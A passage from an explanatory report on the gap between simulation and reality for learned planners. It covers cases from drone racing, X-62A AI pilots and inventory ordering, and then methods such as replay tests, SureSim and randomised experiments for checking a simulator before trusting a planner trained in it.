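3. From the recordings, the researchers calculated how far the drone's own estimates of its position, speed and orientation were from the truth, and how far its real acceleration was from the simulated one.
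4. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

The errors in the drone's estimates varied from flight to flight, so the simulator generated a new plausible pattern of errors for each simulated flight. The acceleration errors were mostly repeatable, so the simulator found the five most similar moments in the recordings and applied a matching correction.

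Swift won 15 of its 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. A pilot evenly matched with its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the wins are better evidence that Swift matched the champions than that it surpassed them.

Four of Swift's ten losses followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two Swift was slower. The policy received no information about the other drone, and its training penalised hitting gates but not opponents. Its training therefore left out an important part of a real race. However, Kaufmann and colleagues don't attribute the losses to the simulator, and a human pilot could have caused some of the collisions.

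To test whether the correction mattered, the researchers compared Swift in simulation with a policy trained under ideal conditions, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All completed the track under ideal conditions. When the researchers added realistic airflow, realistic sensor errors or both, Swift still completed the track, but none of the alternatives finished a single lap. The comparison favoured Swift because only Swift had learned from the real recordings. When the others were also given the model of sensor errors, they got further, but Swift was still the only one to finish reliably. But the test errors came from the same model that Swift had trained with, so the experiment didn't test how well that model matched the real track.

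Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if lighting changes how the track looks, and that it never learned to recover from a crash. Human pilots can handle both situations. Later work has relied less on recordings from a particular course. For example, the drone that Wu and colleagues flew through narrow gaps in 2026 needed no further training after simulation.

### AI pilots in a modified F-16

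The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Its AI pilots came from a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. The programme held a tournament of simulated dogfights in 2020. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the agent that came second. The agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0 in a simulator that modelled the F-16's flight dynamics.

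In December 2022, AI agents from four developers flew a real aircraft against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems. It mentions "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but does not describe them.

Shield AI reports in *Autonomy for the World* that its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day, but that live testing showed that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". On early flights, test pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively before firing its simulated gun. They suggested a rule of thumb for controlling its approach based on its distance from the other aircraft. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately.

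In this case, more clearly than in the other three, an operator links a fault in real use to a difference between simulation and reality. That difference may have been in the reward rather than the simulated physics, because training may have rewarded the agent for winning but not for approaching in a way that pilots considered safe.

By September 2023 the X-62A was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in just over a second. Safety precautions included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet.

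The safety pilots on board never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. But The Air Current describes automatic "safety trips" on the aircraft that monitor more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and give control to a safety pilot. Kohler doesn't say how often the trips intervened or who won the dogfights. The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the record covers a series of different programs rather than one fixed planner.

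*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, criticised the X-62A's tests for not including real sensors or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since addressed the first gap. In April 2026 the X-62A used data from a real infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Other F-16s modified for AI control have begun flight tests under human supervision (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*).

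Researchers have also tested a newer kind of limiter on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that keeps an aircraft within set limits. The software passed all 14 tests in September 2024, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. A person was flying, so the tests don't show how the software would work with an AI pilot.

### Ordering stock with replayed demand

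A retailer that orders too little loses sales, and one that orders too much pays for goods it can't sell. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained a planner to decide how many units of each product to order every week. Its weekly reward was

price × min(demand, stock) − cost × units ordered.

The simulator replayed recorded demand, prices and costs. Replay is a better test for a planner that orders a shop's stock than for one that drives a car. Customers rarely know how much a shop has ordered, so their demand can stay the same whatever the planner does, whereas real drivers would react to the planner's car. It is less safe to assume that orders don't affect suppliers, since an unusually large order could take longer to arrive.

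The recordings had to be corrected for products that sold out, because sales then understate demand. Without this correction, the planner would learn that customers never want more than the retailer had in stock. Madeka and colleagues estimated the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. For example, if 4% of views normally lead to a sale, and the page gets 500 more views after all 60 units have sold, the estimated demand is 60 + 0.04 × 500 = 80 units.

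Madeka and colleagues also prove a limit on the simulator's error. Suppose that the planner chooses from N policies, that the data cover M independent products, and that ε measures the average error in the estimates of missing data. With probability 1 − δ, every policy's simulated return per product is within

R × (ε + √[ln(2N/δ)/(2M)])

of its true value, where R is the largest possible difference between two returns. With a million policies, 80,000 products and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.01. More products would shrink it further but would not reduce ε, just as more simulators do not remove an error that they all share.

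The researchers trained the planner on 104 weeks of data from a dataset of 80,000 products, then tested it on 19 later weeks. It earned 79% of the reward of an ideal planner with perfect foresight, compared with 65% for a standard ordering rule called the newsvendor policy and 74% for an adjusted version of that rule.

In the real trial, the retailer randomly divided 10,000 products between the learned planner and its existing newsvendor policy. Over 26 weeks, the retailer held about 12% less stock (±6 percentage points) of the products assigned to the learned planner, with no measurable change in revenue. Random assignment makes this the strongest comparison of the four cases, but the trial did not include the adjusted rule, which had closed much of the gap in simulation.

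The simulator assumed that suppliers always delivered the full quantity ordered. Madeka and colleagues warn that such an error could make the simulated improvements meaningless. If suppliers often deliver less than ordered, a policy that always orders more could do better in reality than one that looked better in simulation. They recommend constantly checking the simulator against real results.

A follow-up, *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), did this using a new simulator with a more flexible model of how orders arrive. When the researchers replayed the trial in it, the uncertainty range for the predicted change in stock included the real change. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only one measure and was made after the trial's result was known. In two further trials, planners trained with the new model held 11.1% and 3.3%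 more stock than the existing system. Extra stock can prevent lost sales, so these figures alone don't show that the planners did worse. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) has since applied the original training method to five classic types of inventory problem.

### Real data, operating limits and fallbacks

The table compares the precautions in the four cases.

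| Case | Real data used to build or correct the simulation | Limits on the planner | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | Historical winds | No-fly zones around storms | Simple onboard software, engineers on duty |
| Drone racing | Earlier flights, then 50 seconds on the track | One known track | None described |
| X-62A | Test pilots' feedback | Minimum altitude and separation, over 200 aircraft limits | Automatic cut-off, safety pilot |
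| Inventory | Recorded demand, prices and costs | Could not return stock | None described |

All four developers used real data and reported good results, so comparing the cases can't show whether the data made the difference. A developer whose planner failed despite similar data may never have published. The best evidence that correction helps comes from Swift, which Kaufmann and colleagues compared with planners that lacked the correction, although only in simulation. Real recordings aren't always necessary, though. Domain randomisation failed in the tests with Swift, but random disturbances in training helped Wu's drone to fly through real gaps.

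Alexander and colleagues write that the same no-fly zones applied to the learned balloon controller and StationSeeker, so operating limits don't explain why the learned controller navigated better. The limits may explain part of the fleet's safety record, though, because they could have prevented a bad decision by either controller from destroying a balloon.

Fallbacks can also help a planner improve by making it safe to test early versions. The X-62A's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every flight test had been no riskier than normal F-16 flying, even though the AI pilots were "completely unproven". The safety trips and the pilots on board allowed engineers to test an agent, find that it approached other aircraft too aggressively, and retrain it.

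## How to test a simulator before trusting a planner trained in it

The X-62A had already flown when its engineers learned that their AI pilots closed in too aggressively. Engineers can find many such faults earlier by testing the simulator in stages, starting with the cheapest test. They can replay a few recorded commands, then run the trained planner on real tasks, and save field experiments for questions the earlier tests leave open.

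### Replaying the same commands

A replay test sends identical commands to the simulator and the hardware and compares the responses. For the delivery robot, it has four steps.

1. The engineer records a real run, including the time of every command and the robot's starting position, speed and battery charge.
2. The engineer puts the simulated robot in the same starting state and sends it the same commands at the same times.
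3. The engineer compares the two robots' positions and speeds throughout the run.
4. The engineer repeats the real run several times to measure how much the hardware varies.

The repeats show how much real outcomes vary on their own. If ten identical real runs end within 3 cm of one another and the simulated run ends 20 cm away, the simulator is wrong. If the real runs are spread over 20 cm, the same difference could be chance. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that some physical processes are chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the outcomes have little in common. No simulator can reproduce a single run of such a process, so the engineer has to compare the spread of outcomes instead.

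Test results also depend on how long the simulator runs before the engineer corrects it. In a one-step comparison, the engineer resets the simulated robot to its recorded state before every command. If the simulated robot moves 1 mm too far in each tenth of a second, these small errors add up to 60 cm over a one-minute run without resets. The engineer can use one-step comparisons to help locate an error and full runs to check whether it accumulates.

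In Liu and colleagues' scheme, replaying commands tests the transitions and actions, but the observations and rewards need separate tests. To test the observations, an engineer can place the simulated camera where the real one was, give the planner both images and check whether it chooses the same action. To test the rewards, the engineer can score recorded real runs with the simulator's reward function and check that the runs people consider good score higher. For a language-model agent, the equivalent is to send logged tool calls to the simulated tool and compare its replies with the logged ones, including timeouts and refusals.

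A replay test can miss an error that affects the commands and the measurements equally. Suppose the delivery robot's software is set for wheels 20 cm across, but the wheels have worn down to 19 cm. When the software commands 2 m/s, the robot travels at 1.9 m/s, but its wheel counter still reads 2 m/s. The simulated robot also travels at 2 m/s, so the two records agree. When the counter reads 20 m, though, the real robot has travelled only 19 m. A tape measure or an external camera would reveal the error.

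### Why agreement on old behaviour is not enough

Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics part of the reality gap as an average:

dynamics gap = average of D(simulated next states, real next states),

where D is any measure of how much two distributions differ. The average is over situations and actions that occur in the real environment, so its value depends on what the robot does there. An engineer who calculates it from old recordings learns how accurate the simulator is for the old behaviour.

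For example, suppose the robot's old controller never braked harder than 2 m/s². The real floor has only half the simulated grip, but that is enough for such gentle braking. The robot therefore stops from 2 m/s in 1 m both in simulation and on the real floor, and the replay test shows no error. A policy trained to be quick learns to brake as hard as the simulated floor allows, so it slides too far on the real one.

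A similar error can go unnoticed in simulated motors. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that a battery's voltage drops under heavy load, which reduces the force the motors can deliver, and that simulators rarely model this. Recordings of gentle runs would barely show the drop because such runs hardly load the battery. The optimiser searches for the fastest behaviour the simulator allows, so it tends to move towards the limits, where there is the least recorded data.

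The engineer can solve this problem by testing different commands, but not by replaying more old recordings. The replay test can include full braking, sharp turns and heavy loads, ideally in an empty hall. After training, the engineer can also record the commands that the new planner issues in simulation and send them to the real robot. If the simulated and real paths separate at the first hard stop, the engineer can start by checking how the simulator models braking.

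Some checks need no hardware. The engineer can change the simulated traffic or add noise to the controls, as researchers did with nuPlan, or train a policy to find where a learned simulator predicts badly. The planner can also run in a second simulator with different physics. None of these checks can detect an error that the simulators share.

### Running the trained planner itself

Unlike a replayed command sequence, a planner reacts to what happens, and its reactions can correct for a simulator's errors or make them worse. If the real robot drifts to the left, the planner may steer it back, or the robot may end up in a position that was never covered in training. The engineer therefore has to run the planner in a closed loop on real tasks.

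*Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) uses this test on models of fish behavior. Researchers recorded the paths of live fish, trained models on them, and used the models as simulators to train policies for a robot that interacts with fish. They then ran the policies with live guppies. Even the best model learned from data left a significant gap between the simulated and real results. The real outcomes were consistently more spread out, and the researchers name the fish's variability as a major source of the mismatch. A model can reproduce recorded paths well and still leave out how differently individual fish respond to a robot.

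The real test cases used to check a simulator must not also be used to tune it. Suppose the delivery robot's true success rate is 80% and it completes 22 of 25 test deliveries, or 88%. It would do at least this well by chance nearly one time in four. If the engineer then adjusts the simulated floor until the simulator also gives 88%, the simulator will match the test exactly but overstate the true success rate by 8 percentage points. The match is not evidence of accuracy, because the engineer tuned the simulator to produce it. Kadian and colleagues ran a similar risk when they chose among versions of Habitat.

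A simple precaution is to split the real cases into two groups before anyone looks at the results. Engineers use one group to adjust the simulator and set the other aside until the simulator and the planner are final. If they then change the simulator or the planner because of the final test, the next test needs new cases. Retraining the planner also calls for a new test, since the new policy may rely on a different part of the simulator.

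Even a clean test with a few real trials is imprecise. If the robot completes 35 of 50 deliveries, its success rate is probably between about 57% and 83%. The simulator can run thousands of deliveries overnight, and the results can help narrow that range if the engineer corrects them properly.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few reliable measurements with many easily produced predictions. For example, astronomers can use it to count spiral galaxies with a few labels from people and many from a computer program. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply it to robots. Their method, SureSim, uses simulated runs as the predictions and real trials as the reliable measurements.

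The engineer runs the same planner on the same n cases in simulation and on hardware, and on N further cases in simulation only. The corrected estimate is

average of the N simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs.

The second term measures the simulator's error. Suppose the delivery robot completes 90% of 10,000 simulated deliveries. In 50 paired trials, it completes 45 in simulation (90%) and 35 in the building (70%). The estimate is

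90% + (70% − 90%) = 70%.

Pooling all the runs would be a bad mistake, because the 50 real trials would barely affect the result. The pooled rate would be (9,000 + 35)/10,050, or 89.9%.

In this example, the corrected estimate is the same as the plain average of the real trials. The 10,000 simulated runs change the estimate when the paired cases happen to be unusually easy or hard. If the robot had completed 47 of the 50 paired cases in simulation (94%), the estimate would be 90% + (70% − 94%) = 66%. The formula lowers the estimate because the simulated scores suggest that the 50 cases were a little easier than average.

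This works only if failures in simulation help predict which cases will fail in reality. In the original example, the robot fails 5 of the 50 cases in simulation and 15 in the building. If the 5 are among the 15, the differences between paired scores have a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the real scores alone, so the correction makes the estimate more precise. If the simulated and real failures are unrelated, the variance of the differences is 0.30. The correction then adds noise, and the estimate from 50 trials is only about as precise as one from 35 real trials without a simulator.

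### How many real trials a simulator can replace

The engineer can avoid this loss by giving the simulator less weight. The weighted estimate is

real average + λ × (large simulated average − paired simulated average).

With λ = 1, this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. Write σ_real and σ_sim for the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ for the correlation between them across the paired cases. With unlimited simulated runs, the variance of the estimate is

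(σ_real² − 2λρσ_realσ_sim + λ²σ_sim²)/n.

The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_real/σ_sim, where it equals σ_real²(1 − ρ²)/n. The real trials alone would give a variance of σ_real²/n, so n paired trials estimate the mean as precisely as n/(1 − ρ²) unpaired real trials.

| Correlation between simulated and real scores | Value of 50 paired trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 139 |
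| 0.95 | 513 |

With a correlation of 0.3, even unlimited simulation saves almost no work. These figures are also upper limits, because the engineer has to estimate λ from the paired trials, and a small sample gives a poor estimate.

This correlation compares one planner's scores across different cases, whereas the earlier hardware studies mostly compared average scores across different planners. A simulator can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it may rank five planners correctly but be unable to predict which doorway will cause trouble for the best one.

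This correlation can't be high if the simulator passes nearly everything. In the delivery example, with success rates of 90% and 70%, it can be at most about 0.51, so even with the simulated scores, the 50 real trials are worth fewer than 70. The problem is worse if a planner has learned to exploit its simulator and succeeds in every simulated case. The simulated scores then don't vary, so they give no information about which real cases are hard, and the estimate depends entirely on the real trials.

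### What SureSim saved on a real robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm that picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere. One had learned from 200 demonstrations with a toy tomato. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model, which they fine-tuned on seven objects. To measure how well each policy would handle other objects, they used about 120 real ones, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each from a single photograph and added as many as 2,100 more objects in simulation only.

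The researchers scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp that didn't lead to a correct release. To make the pairs match as closely as possible, they used the same random seed for the policy in both settings. For every real starting position, they also averaged 20 simulated runs from different positions within a 2 cm square, since a single run might succeed or fail by luck.

SureSim uses the unweighted correction and puts a range around the estimate. For each possible average score, the calculation tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against that score as the results come in. If the score is the true one, the bets are fair, so the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the stake tenfold. The range excludes every score against which the gambler does so. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing the true average, however few trials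 there are and however the scores are distributed.

The table gives averages over 100 random selections of 60 paired trials.

| Policy | Correlation | Real score | Simulated score, same cases | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tomato | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
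| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.932 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the first policy, SureSim's range was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The variance nearly halved, which in a large sample would make 60 real trials with SureSim about as precise as 116 without it. The measured gain was smaller, probably because a range that is valid for any distribution and any number of trials has to be wider.

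In the last row, π₀ almost always succeeded on hardware, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did, so simulation couldn't narrow the range. An engineer can check for this by comparing the two variances in a small pilot before running a large set of simulations.

More simulation also stops helping after a while. In the second test, the range had nearly stopped shrinking after 500 extra simulated runs. The 60 paired trials limit how well the engineer can know the simulator's error, and more simulations can't change that. Badithela and colleagues treat this limit as an advantage because it keeps the method from becoming overconfident. They also tested an older way of combining real and simulated data, using a second simulator in place of reality. The older method's ranges seemed to contain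 the true average less often as the number of simulations grew.

The guarantee requires the paired cases to be a random sample of the cases that matter. Here that was only approximately true, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection. In the second test, π₀ averaged 0.772 on them and 0.820 on the simulated versions of the real objects, a difference that alone lowers the estimate from 0.825 to about 0.78. If the extra objects are harder than those the robot will meet, the estimate is too low, and SureSim's range doesn't account for that error. A similar error would arise if the delivery robot's engineer simulated the stairs but skipped them in the real trials.

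The researchers also adjusted the simulated lighting to maximize the policy's score in simulation. This would be a serious flaw if they had used that score as a forecast. With the correction, the adjustment does little harm because the paired trials measure any bias it created, provided that the researchers didn't use those trials' real results to choose the lighting.

Both policies learned from demonstrations on real hardware, and the simulator underrated them. For a planner trained by trial and error in the simulator, the correction would probably be negative and the correlation lower. The method would still give a valid range, but it might no longer reduce the number of real trials needed. It also estimates only an average, so it can't rule out a rare and dangerous failure. An engineer who wants limits for individual predictions can use conformal prediction, with scores from real trials.

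In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Weng and colleagues propose another way to use the same kinds of data. They treat the evaluation as a series of bets on the real trials and set the stakes with the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of a gambler's money. They prove that the resulting estimate is better than the plain average of the real trials whenever a set of simulators has some predictive advantage.

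### Which errors a real experiment can correct

These tests measure how well a chosen planner performs, but they don't show whether errors in the simulator ruled out a better plan. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) examines when it is worth trying actions in the real world that the simulator doesn't recommend.

They consider simulators fitted to historical records and distinguish two kinds of error. One comes from how people chose their actions in the past. Suppose that office staff sent the delivery robot through the lobby only when it was quiet, and that the trip took 40 seconds. The trip takes 90 seconds when the lobby is busy, but the records contain no such trips. The simulator therefore predicts 40 seconds for every lobby trip, and a planner trained in it chooses the lobby over a corridor that always takes 50. If the lobby is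 busy half the time, a robot that always goes through it averages 65 seconds.

More records of the same kind would repeat the error, because the staff's choices depended on something the simulator has no data on. A randomised experiment removes this problem, which statisticians call confounding. If a coin toss decides which trips go through the lobby, quiet and busy times both appear in the data in their usual proportions. The experiment also corrects for any increase in lobby traffic since the staff kept their records.

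The other kind is misspecification, which means that the simulator's form can't represent what happens. For example, a simulator that gives each route one fixed time cannot describe a lobby where each robot slows the next. Parikh and colleagues extend the simulation lemma to keep the two errors apart. For transitions, the limit on the difference between simulated and real returns becomes

2γR(shift + misspecification)/(1−γ)²,

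where R is the highest reward per step and "shift" is the error due to past choices and changed conditions. Errors in the rewards split in the same way. For each situation and action that the experiment covers, the shift gives way to a sampling error that falls with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. The misspecification stays in the formula however long the experiment runs.

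In this case, an engineer could still remove it by building a simulator that includes congestion. The analysis assumes that the effects of past hidden conditions fade quickly and that the number of situations and actions is finite.

### Errors about places the planner never visits

A planner that learns from its own experience can correct some of the simulator's errors without an experiment, mainly those that overrate a plan. If the simulator overrates the lobby, the robot goes there, loses time and learns to avoid it. But if the simulator underrates a back staircase with a fast lift beside it, the robot never goes there, so the error can go undetected indefinitely.

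Parikh and colleagues prove this with a chain of states in which the simulator's only error is underestimating the reward at the far end. A planner that follows its current best estimate never reaches the end, and its loss doesn't shrink however long it operates.

An invented HIV testing programme illustrates the problem. Eight teams a day work on a grid of 40 zones, and a wall with a single passage divides the grid into two regions. The simulator's data came from clinics in one region. Its infection rate for the other region is 2%, but a cluster there has a rate of 30%. After 400 days, teams that updated the simulator from their own results had found 58.1% as many cases as a planner with perfect information. They crossed the passage in fewer than 5% of runs. Teams that used the simulator to plan experiments found 85.2%, and teams that sometimes acted on a random but plausible version of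 the simulator found 76.9%.

Experiments cost money at first. In a second invented case, an operator stocks five vending machines, and the simulator underestimates demand by more than half at two of them. The error doesn't show in the sales data because, as in the inventory trial, sales understate demand whenever a product sells out. The table shows earnings as a percentage of what a planner with perfect information would earn.

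| Strategy | 100 days | 400 days | 800 days | 1,600 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the simulator | 89.0 | 66.8 | 48.6 | 37.7 |
| Update it from ordinary sales | 89.0 | 75.6 | 66.8 | 70.7 |
| Experiment first | 76.6 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 75.3 |

This experiment takes about two years to pay for itself, so it isn't worthwhile for an operator who plans to replace the machines after a year. Updating the simulator at all accounts for most of the improvement over following it unchanged.

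*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, a revised version of the paper, makes a more cautious case for experiments. It simulates 999 vending machines for 1,024 days under many kinds of change. When stocking mistakes cost little, no strategy beat the original policy by more than about 3%. When mistakes were expensive but few machines changed, updating from ordinary sales was enough. Experiments were most useful when mistakes were expensive and the change affected many machines. In those cases, if ordinary sales did not reveal the change, experiments improved on the original policy by a median of 72%, compared with 51% for updating.

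The operator doesn't know in advance whether anything has changed, so the cost of a needless experiment also matters. In the worlds where mistakes were expensive and nothing had changed, limited experiments earned about 2% less than updating. Strategies that explored continually earned between 16% and 96% less than the original policy. A limited experiment has a fixed size and length, so the operator can use the simulator to estimate its cost and set a budget before it begins.

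The revision also weakens one of the original paper's recommendations, which was to let the simulator choose where to experiment. Where experiments were most useful, picking at random from the same list of tests worked as well as picking the test with the highest simulated gain. The simulator was still useful for deciding whether to test and for estimating what a test would cost. These results all come from invented worlds, so the boundaries between the cases could differ in a real business. An engineer testing a robot that could injure someone would also have to run the experiments on a closed site, which may lack some of the conditions that matter.

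### Official rules on credible simulation

Regulators have to decide when a manufacturer's simulated results count as evidence. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets out how authorities approve fully automated vehicles, addresses this in part of an annex that covers five properties of a simulator: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits its intended purpose.

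The manufacturer has to describe the simulator's assumptions and limits, document where its data comes from and explain how it controls changes to the software. It must also check the code for errors, identify which settings affect the results most and estimate the remaining uncertainty. For validation, the manufacturer chooses performance measures, compares simulated results with physical tests and justifies the level of agreement it accepts. The assessment limits the situations for which the simulator can support an approval.

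Many countries apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations. UN Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, allows simulation for situations that are hard to create on a track or road. The manufacturer must show that the simulator is valid for those situations, including how well its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the regulation's own track tests. UN Regulation No. 171, on systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, includes credibility principles much like the EU's. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving, which relies on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a structured safety case, physical tests and monitoring of vehicles in use.

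NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grew out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. It applies to simulations that inform important decisions. The 2016 edition sets a scale of 0 to 4 for eight factors, including validation, the origin of the input data, uncertainty and the robustness of the results. A simulator gets the top rating for validation only if its outputs agree with the real system over its full range of operation in its real environment. Agreement with data from a similar system can earn a lower rating. Analysts who use a simulation outside its limits must warn decision-makers.

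These rules mainly treat the simulator as a tool for assessing a design, and they don't set a separate test for a planner optimised in the same simulator. A manufacturer could validate its simulator on ordinary braking, meet the agreed level of accuracy, and then train a planner that brakes at the limit of grip. NASA's top rating would cover this if "full range" included such braking. Under the EU's requirement that the simulator suit its purpose, an assessor could ask about such braking, but would have to think of the question.

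An engineer can go further than the rules require by including the trained planner's own behaviour in the validation tests and repeating those tests after each round of training. The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying identical commands | Wrong motion, delays and motor responses | Errors outside the replayed behaviour, or shared by commands and sensors | Minutes to hours of hardware time |
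| Changing the simulator or using a second one | Dependence on particular traffic, settings or software | Errors that all the simulators share | Computing and the work of building variants |
| Running the trained planner on unused real cases | The combined effect of all mismatches in those cases | Rare failures and untested conditions | Staff, hardware and possible damage |
| Combining paired trials with many simulations | The simulator's average error, with a valid range for the real score | Rare failures, and cases that the real trials leave out | Dozens of paired trials and a simulated copy of each |
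| Randomised real experiments | Misleading historical data, and good plans that the simulator underrates | Effects that the simulator's equations can't represent | Lower returns during the experiment, and some risk |
| Official credibility assessment | Poor documentation, unverified code and weak validation | Exploitation outside the validated cases | Extensive records, physical tests and audits |
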